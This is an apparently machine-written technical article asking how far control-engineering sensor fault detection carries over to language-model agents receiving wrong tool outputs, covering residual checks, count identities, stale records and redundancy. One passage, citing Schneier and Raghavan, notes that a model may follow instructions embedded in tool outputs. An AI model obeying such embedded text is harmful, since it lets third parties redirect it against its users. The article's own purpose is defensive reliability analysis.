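# Where the comparison between faulty sensors and wrong tool outputs fails for language-model agents

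## How sensor checking works and why it is compared to agent tools

Fault detection is the branch of control engineering that identifies instruments and machines that no longer work as designed. For sensors, this means deciding, while the system is running, whether a reading still reflects the quantity the sensor is meant to measure. Aircraft, chemical plants and cars depend on this because their automatic controllers act on whatever readings they receive.

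A language-model agent depends on its tools in a similar way. A large language model (a system trained to predict text) calls outside tools, such as a search engine, a database or a code runner, and works out its next step from what they return. Sometimes a tool returns a wrong answer that looks right, which puts the agent in roughly the position of an autopilot with a blocked airspeed tube. Engineers have worked on that problem for decades, so it is natural to think of borrowing their methods.

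### The two loops

In a control loop, a sensor measures something about a physical process. An estimator, software that contains a mathematical model of the process, combines this measurement with earlier ones to infer the state. The state consists of the quantities that determine what the process will do next, many of which no sensor measures. A controller compares the estimate with the goal and acts on the process. The process responds, and the sensor measures again. In a large building's heating system, for example, a thermometer measures the air temperature in the hall, the estimator infers how much heat the walls hold, the controller opens or closes the boiler valve, and the building warms or cools.

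Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write the physical side of the loop in its standard form:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, w)$$

$$y = h(x, w)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change, $u$ the controller's command, $w$ the outside disturbances and $y$ the observation. The function $f$ describes how the process changes, and $h$ gives the reading a working sensor would produce in a given state. An engineer who knows both functions can predict the next reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual, and many sensor checks start from it.

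In an agent loop, the model receives a task and writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the call and returns the result. The model reads the result and either writes another call or answers. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes this cycle as a control loop and calls the language model a "cognitive controller". In its account, the agent receives a partial observation of its environment at each step, updates its memory, reasons and picks an action. The environment then changes and sends feedback into the next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) includes a control loop in its definition of an agent, along with an interface, a state representation and a set of permissions.

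*AgentRobustBench* (2026) models tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of acting on a state that is only partly visible. The hidden state contains the user's intent, the actual implementation of every tool and the current health of every service. A plant operator can't see a sensor's health directly either, so the two loops are alike in this respect.

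| Control loop | Agent loop | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process | Files, databases, websites, services | What the loop observes and changes |
| Sensor | Tool | Gives access to it |
| Reading | Tool output | Evidence for the next step |
| Estimator | No separate part: the model reads the output | Infers the state |
| Controller | Language model | Chooses the next action |
| Validity flag | Error code | Marks a result as unusable |

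A validity flag is a status code that many industrial sensors send along with the value, to mark it as good, doubtful or bad.

The match is loosest in the row for sensor and tool, because a tool answers a question and a thermometer does not. Eslami and Yu do not put tool outputs in the place of $y$. They set them beside the observations, as a signal of their own:

$$z(t) = \mathcal{T}\big(I(t - \tau_z(t))\big)$$

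where $I$ is everything the agent had at hand when it made the call and $\tau_z$ is the time the tool takes. The output thus depends on what the agent already knew. (The formula also has a term for lateness and no separate term for error, which is a fair picture of where control theorists have so far put their attention.) Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, break the dependence into parts: a tool's output is accurate when the request, the surrounding context and the tool itself are all accurate. A wrong result can therefore begin with the agent's own badly phrased request, and nobody would call that a sensor fault.

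### Kinds of fault and kinds of check

A loud fault gives a clear sign that something has failed, such as the blank display of a thermometer with a flat battery. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives everyday examples for tools: a file the agent has no permission to read, a web service that returns code 503 ("unavailable"), and a script that stops with a non-zero exit code.

A silent fault produces output that looks correct. A thermometer hanging in direct sun shows 31 degrees on a cool day, and nothing on the display marks the number as wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) gives an example for tools, in which an agent uses a sample catalogue's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that one program accepts from another) to ask how many entries meet two conditions. The documentation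 gets one filter's name slightly wrong, so the API ignores that filter and counts all the entries that meet the other condition. The response is well formed and carries code 200, the web's code for success, but the count is wrong.

Researchers began studying silent faults in agents rather late. Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most methods for recovering from tool errors assumed an explicit error signal. Their examples of errors without one were a broken calculator that returns 21 or 205 when the answer is 25, and an object detector that labels a tomato as an apple. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, built an experiment around the distinction between signaled and silent faults. Three of his four artificial faults (a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter) give the agent an error message, and the fourth returns a value of the right type and shape but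 with altered content.

Engineers also separate faults by origin. A random fault comes from wear or noise and affects a single device at an unpredictable time, as when a light bulb burns out. A systematic fault is an error of design or specification, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a maker of alarm clocks programs the wrong date for the change to summer time, every clock of that model will be wrong on the same morning, and replacing one with another of the same model won't help. The misnamed filter is a systematic fault, because the same request produces the same wrong count however often the agent sends it. *SilentProbe* (2026) gives similar evidence for commercial APIs, where the way a provider publishes a constraint predicts silent failure better than the provider's identity does.

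*A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) classifies faults by how long they last, as permanent, intermittent or transient, and the distinction also applies to experiments on agents. Kraishan's faults occur once and then clear, so a second call would succeed, whereas Dip and colleagues inject faults that repeat on every call. An agent that simply retries would therefore seem competent in Kraishan's experiments but not in Dip and colleagues'.

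Sensor checks fall into two families. Hardware redundancy uses several sensors to measure the same quantity so that their readings can be compared, much as someone might check a kitchen clock against a phone. Airliners carry several airspeed probes for this reason, and with three of them, a bad reading can be rejected when the other two agree. Analytical redundancy replaces the duplicate sensor with an equation. For example, a driver whose speedometer shows 60 kilometres per hour, but who passes a kilometre post every 45 seconds by her watch, can calculate from distance and time that she is really travelling at 80. For an agent, the equivalent of a duplicate sensor would be a second database with the same facts. The equivalent of the equation could be a rule that Dip and colleagues test on counts, which says that the entries that meet a condition and the entries that do not must add up to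 the total.

### The usual sensor faults, and what they look like in a tool

Lists of sensor faults differ slightly between industries. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) covers noise, drift, stuck readings and missing data. For smart homes, *Tureis* (2026) lists outliers, spikes, stuck values, high noise and drift as the most common faults in which a sensor keeps reporting. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which covers vibration sensors on structures, adds a constant offset, a wrong amplification and a detached cable. Most of these faults fall into five types: bias, drift, a stuck value, noise and dropout.

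Dropout, the loss of readings, has the clearest counterpart in agent tools. A timeout or a 503 error is a dropout that is easy to detect. It is harder to notice when a page of search results leaves out part of the full list without warning.

A stuck sensor repeats one value for longer than the process it measures could plausibly stay constant. *Tureis* adds that the value may lie well inside the normal range, which makes the fault hard to notice. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) gives a physical example, in which the small vane that measures an aircraft's angle to the oncoming air can jam. Kraishan mentions a similar fault in tools, where a cache (a store of earlier answers) returns an out-of-date value of the correct type. The two faults are much alike, but the usual way of detecting a stuck sensor doesn't carry over to agents. Engineers spot a stuck vane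 from a long series of unchanging readings, and an agent has no such series because it typically asks its question only once.

Bias is a constant offset, often caused by poor calibration, and an engineer can subtract a known bias from every later reading. The catalogue with the ignored filter resembles a biased instrument in that its count can only err upwards and repeats the error on the next identical request. But the size of the error depends on the question, so no fixed correction can be subtracted from later counts. The count is almost right if nearly every entry meets the ignored condition, and far too high if hardly any does.

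Noise is random scatter around the true value. A database lookup or a calculator has practically none, but tools that are trained models have something like it, because an object detector or a second language model can give different answers to nearly identical inputs.

Drift is a deviation that grows slowly, which makes it hard to recognise even in physical plants. In *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023), a sudden bias immediately shifts the average gap between reading and forecast, and a loss of precision widens the spread. Linear drift moves the average so slowly that an operator can mistake it for a real change in the flow. An ageing search index may behave a little like this. Kraishan uses "schema drift" for a different kind of fault, in which a parameter's name changes overnight and the tool then rejects the call with an error.

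None of these lists includes the fault in the catalogue example, where the tool returned a correct count of something the agent had not asked about. The equivalent sensor fault would be an accurate reading of the cellar's temperature when someone had asked for the hall's. This can hardly happen without a wiring mistake, because a sensor has a fixed place in the plant. An engineer who classifies faults by cause might call the tool's fault a specification fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies sensor faults by root cause, so heat that bends a housing and heat that slowly shifts a calibration fall into different categories. Applied to tools, the same method would put a filter name that is wrong in the documentation and one that the model made up into different categories, even though both produce the same count.

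### Whether the methods carry over

Du and Chan (2026) make the fullest case for transfer in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in networked control, where sensors, controllers and machinery communicate over a shared and imperfect network. They propose treating the language model as one more imperfect network component. Its response time is a delay. A failed call to it is a lost packet, and the loop keeps the last good value until the next one arrives. Its output comes in discrete tokens, which amounts to rounding. A hallucination, a plausible but wrong output, is a corrupted measurement that the loop has accepted. Control theory has tools for each of these problems, and Du and Chan say those tools still apply directly.

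The argument turns on the hallucination. Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal setting that the model should hand to a fast conventional controller, for example a target speed, and let the model actually hand over

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta, \qquad P(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

In the second expression, $\beta(\varepsilon)$ is an upper bound on the probability that the error $\delta$ exceeds any given size $\varepsilon$. If such a bound exists and the controller's commands change at most in proportion to the error, the error reaches the plant as a disturbance of limited size, and a loop built to tolerate such disturbances stays stable. Du and Chan present this as a design template, not a theorem. Later in the survey they concede that the bound is missing, because a model stays confident when it is wrong and so nobody can yet infer its error rate from its output probabilities.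 Their mapping also concerns faults of the language model itself, inside loops that steer physical equipment. An agent that reads a wrong result from a database is a related case, but the survey supports applying the mapping there only by extension.

Much of the other work that favours the comparison also concerns physical systems. Eslami and Yu study agents that adjust controllers in vehicles and robots, and they class document retrieval as "measurement augmentation". *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviews designs that give each feedback loop of a plant its own agent, and others that hand control to a conservative fallback when the model runs out of attempts. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, take the widest view. They consider what control and language models can each offer the other, and hope for language models as trustworthy as their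 "electromechanical counterparts". Most of these systems act on a plant with known dynamics, whereas a literature search has no such plant.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, are more doubtful. They review established methods for building dependable systems, including fault injection and watchdog timers, which catch a program stuck in a loop. They point out that an agent's failures come from a probabilistic planner that drifts, rather than from broken hardware or explicit logic errors, and that how to adapt the older concepts to such a planner "remains an open question". They use "operational hallucination" to mean repeated tool calls that make no progress. In one run, the agent had to compute an average profit from a file. It got the answer right early on, then repeated the identical calculation until it hit the turn limit. The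 tool worked each time, so their doubt is about comparing the planner to a controller, and mostly not about comparing tools to sensors. The study is a small pilot with four tasks and seven models that are now old. They still borrow from control engineering for the remedy they sketch, a simple supervisor that can overrule the planner.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, raises a broader objection. They write that designers of older AI systems could assume trusted sensors. Fooling a radar took stealth or jamming because a radar return has to obey physics, whereas "semantic observations have no physics" and a text can contain any claim. They add that a language model receives data and commands through the same path, so it may follow an instruction contained in a tool output. They are concerned with attackers, but the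 point about physics applies equally to a wrong entry in a database that no one has tampered with.

These doubts rest on three claimed differences between the loops. The first is that an agent's tools lack a shared physical model. The functions $f$ and $h$ relate a plant's readings to each other and to its past, but no common equation relates the outputs of a search engine, a calendar and a code runner. The second is that agents have little redundancy. Designers put duplicate probes on an aircraft, while an agent often has a single source for a given fact, or several that copied it from the same place. The third, which concerns the empty row in the table, is that an engineer can place a check between a control loop's separate estimator and controller, whereas in an agent one model both interprets the result and decides what to do about it.

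## Theory: what a consistency check needs and what tool outputs supply

Analytical redundancy works only where correct readings must satisfy some relation. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, write that every method of failure detection relies on such relations between measured variables. In a plant, these relations come from physics. An agent's tool outputs are unevenly constrained, because counts from a database must satisfy an exact relation, while a summary of a report must satisfy hardly any.

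### A balance check on a tank

Water runs into a tank at 10 litres per minute and out at 8, so the contents rise by 2 litres per minute. Three meters measure these three rates. Since no water appears or vanishes on the way, the readings of working meters should cancel:

$$r = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}} - \dot{V}$$

Here $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the readings for inflow and outflow, $\dot{V}$ is the measured rise and $r$ is the residual. With correct readings, $r$ is 10 − 8 − 2 = 0. If a faulty outflow meter reads 9, $r$ is 10 − 9 − 2 = −1.

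Real meters are noisy, so the residual is never exactly zero even when all three work. This is why Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divide fault detection into two stages, generating the residual and then deciding what it means. Suppose noise makes the healthy residual vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. A common rule raises an alarm when the residual is more than three standard deviations from zero, which is 0.6 here, so a residual of −1 easily triggers it.

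The choice of threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about one healthy residual in 370 exceeds three standard deviations by chance, which produces about four false alarms a day at one check per minute. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts them to roughly one every eleven days but makes real faults harder to catch. The faulty meter's residual scatters around −1, so the share of its readings that trigger the alarm falls from 98% to 84%. A smaller error of 0.4 litres per minute triggers the original alarm on only 16% of readings and the stricter one on about 2%.

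Like noise, errors in the model can move the residual even when every meter is in order. If 0.3 litres per minute evaporates on a hot day and the equation leaves this out, the contents rise by only 1.7, the residual centres on +0.3, and false alarms become about 25 times as common. Chow and colleagues address this problem in their paper. They start from a list of plausible versions of the model, with different rates of evaporation for example, and search for combinations of present and past readings that stay close to zero under all of them. The calculation ranks these checks from least to most disturbed by model errors. They add that a low-ranked check may still be worth keeping if it reacts very strongly to one particular failure.

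### Which meter is wrong

The alarm shows that something is wrong with the tank or its meters. Engineers call this detection. Isolation, or finding the faulty part, takes more information. The residual would also be −1 if the inflow meter read 9, or if the gauge for the contents showed a rise of 3. A residual of +1 could come from a leak of 1 litre per minute with every meter correct, or from an outflow meter that read 7.

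One remedy is to write several equations and leave a different sensor out of each. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, credits these "structured residuals" to Gertler, whose 1998 work chooses the weights in each equation so that one measured variable has no effect on the residual. A fault in that variable's sensor then leaves this residual at zero while others change, and the pattern indicates which sensor is faulty. Isermann's example is the motor-driven valve that regulates cabin pressure in an airliner. He derives four residuals from the motor's electrical and mechanical equations. One is independent of the measured voltage, another of the current, and another of the angle of the valve's flap. Combined with running estimates of the motor's resistance and friction, the residuals allowed the system to tell ten faults apart. Some pairs of faults still had similar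 symptoms. For example, a rise in the motor's resistance and an offset in the voltage sensor differed in only one symptom.

### Faults that satisfy the equation

If both flow meters read 1 litre per minute too high, the residual is 11 − 9 − 2 = 0, so no threshold will catch the fault.

*Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) explains this geometrically. Each set of three readings is a point in space, and the points at which inflow equals outflow plus rise form a plane. Healthy readings lie on this plane, and the residual measures how far a point is from it. The point (10, 9, 2) is off the plane, so the check detects a fault. If the true values are (10, 8, 2) but the readings are (11, 9, 2), the check misses both errors because together they move the point along the plane. Since the check compares the readings only with one another, it misses any fault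 that keeps them consistent.

### The same check on a database count

Take a database with 120 red records, of which 30 are large, and an agent that asks how many records are both red and large. Every red record is either large or not large, so for any two conditions $A$ and $B$ the counts must satisfy

$$N(A \wedge B) + N(A \wedge \neg B) = N(A)$$

where $N$ is the number the tool returns, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Dip and colleagues call this rule the count identity. The agent sends only its own query. The harness sends the other two.

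A correct API returns 30 for the large red records and 90 for the red records that are not large, which add up to 120. An API that ignores the size filter returns 120 for both, so the sum is 240 instead of 120 and the check fails.

This is a better equation than the tank's. It comes from logic, so it has no constants to measure, and a count has no noise, so the threshold can be zero. So the claim that tools have no shared model to check against is false for filtered counts.

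Requests with several conditions need several tests. Suppose the agent asks for records that are red, large and new, and the API ignores the colour. A test that varies only the last condition checks whether the counts for red, large, new records and red, large, old records add up to the count for all red, large records. The API ignores the colour in all three counts, so they still add up. Only the test that varies the colour fails. Dip and colleagues tried this on 36 count tasks in which the API ignored one field. Testing one randomly chosen condition exposed the fault in a third of the tasks, and testing every condition exposed it in 83%. In the remaining tasks, the ignored field made no difference to the count.

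Together, the tests also isolate faults to some extent, as Gertler's residuals do. If the API ignores a filter, only the test that varies that filter fails. If the API joins the conditions with "or" where the request had "and", every test fails. But the pattern of failures doesn't distinguish between possible causes of an ignored filter, such as a misprint in the documentation, a name that the model invented, or a bug in the server.

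### What the count identity misses

Suppose the API matches labels by their first letters. Fifteen of the red records carry the label "largest", and the API counts them as large. It returns 45 for the large records and 75 for the rest. The sum is 120, so the identity holds, and the agent reports 45 instead of 30. As with the two flow meters, an error in one number cancels an error in the other. Dip and colleagues built a similar fault, in which the API matches words by their stem. It made the count wrong in 32 of 36 tasks, and the check never flagged an error.

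A different equation can catch the same fault. If the red records consist of 75 small, 30 large and 15 "largest", querying each label should return counts that add up to 120. The API that matches first letters returns 75, 45 and 15, which add up to 135. This test requires the full list of labels, so it is harder to run than one that only adds "not" to a query. Still, it shows why engineers prefer to have several equations for one plant.

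The identity also doesn't test whether the agent asked the right question. Dip and colleagues collected 60 wrong answers that their other checks had missed on six public APIs, and replayed the agents' final queries. The count identity would have caught 8 of them. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of the two conditions, which left nothing to test. In the other 38 it had written a query with a different meaning, for example by typing a term as plain text when it should have searched a particular field. The API returned correct counts for these queries, so the identity still held.

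### What the count identity assumes

The identity holds only if the filter has exactly two outcomes. If 10 of the 120 red records have no size entry, many databases will count them neither as large nor as not large. The sum is then 30 + 80 = 110, and a correct API fails the test. A three-way version by Rigger and Su adds the records with a missing value as a separate group. Dip and colleagues mention this version but do not use it.

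The check also needs a total that doesn't change between queries. If someone adds two red records after the red query but before the total query, 30 + 90 no longer equals the new total of 122. Some services return estimated totals, which cause the same mismatch. An engineer would respond by allowing a small difference, but this brings the same compromise as in the tank example, because the check begins to miss small faults.

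A total that changes between queries can also hide a fault. Another of Dip and colleagues' tests repeats the query with a different filter value, such as "small" instead of "large". If the count stays exactly the same, the API has probably ignored the filter. In their experiment with iNaturalist, a public database of wildlife sightings, the total changed slightly between the two queries. The counts differed only for that reason, so four wrong answers passed the test.

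Even a failed identity doesn't prove the reported count wrong. An API that drops the word "not" returns the correct 30 for the first query and 30 again for the second, which add up to 60 instead of 120. The alarm is justified because the API mishandled a query, but that was the second query, which the harness itself issued. The same thing happens in the tank when the contents gauge fails and the alarm casts doubt on a sound outflow meter.

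Little is known about how often these conditions fail in practice. In two small samples, the identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, and checking it raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers from their agents.

### How many operations have an exact check

To find out how widely such checks apply, Dip and colleagues read the documentation of 13 public APIs, mostly scientific databases, and sorted 84 operations by the checks they permit. They call a check exact if every correct API must pass it, and they found at least one exact check for 61 of the 84 operations.

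| Kind of operation | Operations | With an exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Search or list | 43 | 43 |
| Look up one item by its identifier | 16 | 5 |
| Other reads | 9 | 4 |
| Aggregate | 6 | 5 |
| Write | 5 | 0 |
| Fetch further pages | 4 | 3 |
| Count | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 84 | 61 |

The figure makes the operations look easier to check than they are. Only 25 of them fit the count identity, while 56 allow the test that swaps a filter's value and 47 allow a check that every returned record meets the filter. That last check catches records that don't belong in the list but not records that the API should have returned and didn't, and an agent that asks for all clinical trials of a drug may care more about the missing ones. Lookups by identifier are harder to check because a single value, such as a gene's length or a person's date of birth, usually isn't part of a sum that can be tested.

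The zero for writes is a little too low, because an agent can often read back what it has just written, and Dip and colleagues didn't count that check. But all 13 APIs are well documented, which probably raises the share. Dip and colleagues expect a lower one among undocumented tools and tools that return free text, which many agents use constantly.

### Testing without knowing the answer

To test a program, software testers need a way to decide whether its output is correct, which they call an oracle. This is easy for a sorting routine. But for a program that forecasts the weather or searches a billion pages, nobody has the right answer to compare with, and testers call this the oracle problem. An agent has the same problem on almost every tool call, because it calls the tool to get an answer it doesn't have.

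Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how several outputs relate to each other. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3 radians, but she knows it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that returns two different values has a bug. Dip and colleagues trace the method to a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, and describe their count identity as a relation of this kind. Rigger and Su used the three-way version to find bugs in database engines. Other researchers have applied metamorphic relations to web APIs, offline and before use. Dip and colleagues change the timing by having their harness test the relation on every call while the agent is working.

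This is the same as analytical redundancy and has the same limits. For example, a program that returns zero for every sine passes the test above.

A control engineer derives most relations from one model of the plant, and a tank's balance equation also constrains readings that whoever wrote it didn't have in mind. A software tester has to invent relations for each program. For an agent with forty tools, someone therefore has to write relations for each tool, and the work done for the database doesn't help with the calendar.

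### Outputs with no equation

Some tools offer few relations to check. A search engine with strict matching offers one, which is that adding a word to the query should never add results. But modern engines rank pages by estimated relevance, so an extra word can properly bring up a page that the shorter query left out. Even where the relation holds, it applies only to the list of results, not to the claims made on the pages.

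Summaries are harder to check. Two good summaries of the same report can differ in every sentence, so requesting a second summary and comparing it with the first gives no useful residual. A few partial checks are possible, such as checking that every number in the summary appears in the report or follows from numbers that do. But a summary would pass that check even if it copied every figure correctly and left out the paragraph that retracts them.

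When a tool returns a judgement, the agent can at least check it by asking the opposite question. If a model used as a tool classifies a contract as risky, it should not also answer yes when the agent asks whether the contract is safe. A contradiction reveals a problem but not which answer is wrong. Agreement is very weak evidence that the judgement is right, because a model that misread a clause will probably misread it both times.

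Where no relation exists, a response can only be checked on its own. In a plant, the simplest such check is whether a reading falls within a range. Isermann calls such limit checks simple and reliable, but notes that they react only after a fairly large change. If the tank's outlet pipe can carry 20 litres per minute, a range check accepts every reading from 0 to 20, including the faulty 9. The check does use some physical knowledge. A reading of 35 must be wrong because the pipe can't carry that much, and a reading in kilograms means that someone has connected the wrong instrument.

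The usual counterpart for tools is a schema, which describes the fields a response must contain and the type of each value. A schema for the database count might require a non-negative whole number, so 30, 45 and 120 would all pass. Schemas therefore constrain the form of an output much more than its truth.

Schemas are more useful for checking requests than for checking responses. All 84 operations that Dip and colleagues examined have a published list of parameters, so a harness can reject a request that uses an unlisted name, which the API could otherwise ignore. This catches a misnamed filter but not a valid name with a badly formatted value. In the iNaturalist experiment, the documentation given to the agents put the day before the month in a date. The request went through because the parameter's name was on the list, and the API silently discarded the date.

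A harness can also learn rules from past responses, such as the usual range of a field or a fixed relation between two fields. Dip and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate of a rule that has held on $n$ correct responses as $1/(n+2)$. The best-supported rule in one of their experiments had held 52 times, which gives 1.9%, but they required a rate below 1% before withholding a result because it broke a rule. On their count tasks, learned rules were almost useless, firing in 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of the runs without one. A wrong count looks just like a right one, even on close inspection. The remaining option is to rely on the model's own knowledge of what a sensible answer would be, which also has problems.

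### Stale records and stuck sensors

The tank's meters report every minute, so evidence against a faulty meter can build up. Suppose the outflow meter reads only 0.3 litres per minute too high. Each residual then has a 7% chance of exceeding the threshold of 0.6, and the alarm takes 15 readings on average. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does better by adding up small deviations:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} - r_t - k)$$

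Here $r_t$ is the residual at time $t$, which the formula subtracts because this fault makes it negative, and $k$ is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.15 and a limit of 1, the alarm takes about seven readings to go off, and false alarms are rarer than with the simple threshold.

The method works because each sensor reading has new noise but the same error, so averaging many readings cancels out the noise and leaves the error. Repeating a query doesn't help an agent against a systematic fault, because a hundred identical answers are no better evidence than one. Repetition helps only against errors that change from call to call, such as the variation in another language model's answers.

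Unchanging readings reveal a stuck sensor even when the quantity it measures is steady, because a working sensor's readings vary slightly. An outflow meter might vary between 7.9 and 8.1, so twenty consecutive readings of exactly 8.00 suggest that it is stuck. Database records don't have this noise, so repeated calls can't distinguish a correct entry for the population of India from one that nobody has updated for fifteen years. Both return the same number every time.

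*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested what agents do with such records. The software saves the tool responses from a normal run, then replays the run with only one response altered, so that any change in the agent's behaviour comes from that fault. In ten of the 120 scenarios, the altered response contained an outdated value, and the agent passed if it warned that the value might be out of date. Five set-ups (four models, one of them in two harnesses) each passed between four and six of the ten.

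In one scenario, the task was to find the most recent figure for India's population. The tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year, instead of the current 1.43 billion. Three of the five set-ups presented the census figure as current, and the other two accounted for the date and gave the 2024 figure.

Mazumder and Lia then tried several remedies on the weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3. Retrying failed calls raised its score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 with every remedy, even with all of them combined. One would expect this, because a retry fetches the same old record. They conclude that the harness needs to check timestamps or apply an explicit rule about how recent a source must be. The evidence is thin because it comes from ten scenarios that they wrote themselves, and they ask readers to treat the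 findings as a hypothesis. Three of the four models also date from 2025 or earlier, though the newest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed only five of the ten.

Checking whether a value is too old requires its timestamp and a limit on how fast the value can change. In the tank, if neither pipe can carry more than 10 litres per minute, a measurement of the contents from five minutes ago is off by at most 50 litres. The engineer can calculate this from the model of the plant and decide whether the error matters. For a database record, someone has to specify for each field how error grows with age. Last year's population figure is good enough for most purposes but last week's share price is not, and an agent can't tell this from the format of either record. Many tools also return no date, or return the date of the query, which is worse because it can make old data look current.

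### Sending test queries

Agents have the advantage in one respect, because most fault diagnosis in plants is passive. The engineer watches the readings that normal operation produces. Sheikhi and colleagues describe the alternative, active diagnosis, as promising but underexplored. In active diagnosis, the engineer feeds the plant an input designed to reveal a fault, which helps most when noise is high or when the fault resembles an ordinary disturbance. Isermann suggests it for the cabin-pressure valve. If the motor's voltage stays constant for a long time, some faults become impossible to tell apart, but a short test signal on the voltage distinguishes them.

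For the tank, an operator could close the outlet valve for a minute. The true outflow is then zero, so a meter that still reads 1 is the faulty one. But the test interrupts the water supply, and in a chemical reactor or an aircraft such a test may not be an option. Sheikhi and colleagues point out that the best test input is also hard to work out, because the optimisation problem often can't be solved in reasonable time.

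A tool that only reads data has neither difficulty. The harness can send it any query, in any order, without changing the database. The count identity depends on this, since two of its three counts are not needed for the task. For requests with two or three conditions, Dip and colleagues' full check used 5.2 extra queries on average. Stopping at the first failed test reduced this to 2.3 for faulty results and still caught 97% of the faults the check was designed for, as many as the full check did. Sound results still needed all 5.2, because the check stops early only when a test fails.

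This freedom also partly makes up for agents' lack of readings over time. A plant operator gets a new reading every minute, under conditions she mostly can't choose. An agent gets no such stream, but its harness can change one condition of a query and hold the others fixed, which is close to a controlled experiment. When such a test fails, the harness can withhold the count, which removes nearly all the wrong answers from the kinds of fault the test detects.

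The advantage doesn't extend to tools that take actions. An agent can't book a flight a second time to check whether the first booking worked, and it can't try out an email without sending it. Paid services also charge for every extra query, and many free ones limit the number of queries.

A consistency check can't detect wrong answers that all agree with one another, whichever queries it uses. Dip and colleagues built an API that inflates every filtered count and adjusts its other answers so that the identity still holds. Their full check caught 2.8% of its wrong counts, and choosing the tested conditions at random did no better. The same problem can arise without malice. If a database is loaded from a bad file, its answers will be wrong but its sums will still add up, and only a source outside the database can reveal the error.

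## Redundancy: what a second source adds

Engineers often check a sensor by installing two more of the same kind and trusting the majority. How much this helps depends on how often the sensors are wrong together, and the same is true of databases, websites and language models.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each of three sources gives a wrong value with probability $p$, and an error in one makes an error in the others no more likely. The majority fails if exactly two sources are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

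$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With $p$ = 0.05, this gives 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, or about 0.7%, so the vote cuts errors to roughly a seventh. The formula slightly overstates the error rate because it assumes that two wrong sources always agree. If two faulty thermometers show 12 and 31 degrees, there is no majority, and the operator at least knows that something is wrong.

When two sources disagree, the agent knows that at least one is wrong but has no majority to follow. If each source has the same 5% error rate and their errors are independent, both are right 90.25% of the time, one is wrong 9.5% of the time, and both are wrong 0.25% of the time. An agent that answers only when the two agree would therefore be wrong in at most 0.25% of cases, which is better than the three-way vote, but it would give no answer in almost a tenth of cases. A third source mainly lets the agent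 answer in those cases.

### Errors with a shared cause

Now let a tenth of each source's errors come from one cause that affects all three, such as a power cut or a bad file that all of them load. Reliability engineers call this share $\beta$, and the vote then fails with probability

$$P \approx \beta p + 3q^2 - 2q^3, \qquad q = (1-\beta)p$$

The first term is the probability of a shared-cause error, which voting cannot correct. The rest is the earlier formula applied to the remaining error rate $q$. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the first term is 0.005 and the rest is about 0.006, so the vote fails 1.1% of the time.

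| Number of sources | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

Going from three sources to thirteen nearly eliminates the independent errors but only halves the total in the right-hand column. The shared cause keeps the total from falling below 0.5%, so reducing it further requires removing that cause.

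The extreme case is a source that copies another and so shares all its errors. Suppose a website is right 95% of the time about whether a flight has been cancelled. Its report of a cancellation is 19 times as likely if the flight has been cancelled as if it hasn't. Someone who started with even odds now has odds of 19 to 1, and a matching report from a second, independent site with the same record raises them to 361 to 1. But a site that copies the first would show the same report whether or not it was true, so the odds would stay at 19 to 1.

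Partial copying does more damage than one might expect. If the second site copies with probability $c$ and otherwise checks for itself, its agreement multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{c + 0.95(1-c)}{c + 0.05(1-c)}$$

This falls from 19 when $c$ is zero to 6.6 when $c$ is 0.1 and 1.9 when $c$ is 0.5. An agent that finds the same figure on two sites learns rather little from the second if it can't rule out that one copied the other.

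### Costs, and a crash with three sensors

Hardware redundancy has its own costs and failures, though people who doubt the comparison between sensors and tools usually assume that it is sound and that agents merely lack it. The owner pays for each extra sensor, its wiring and its calibration, and on an aircraft also for carrying its weight. Extra sensors also add faults to repair. If each sensor has an independent 5% chance of a fault, the chance that at least one of three is faulty is 14%, so mechanics are nearly three times as likely to have something to repair.

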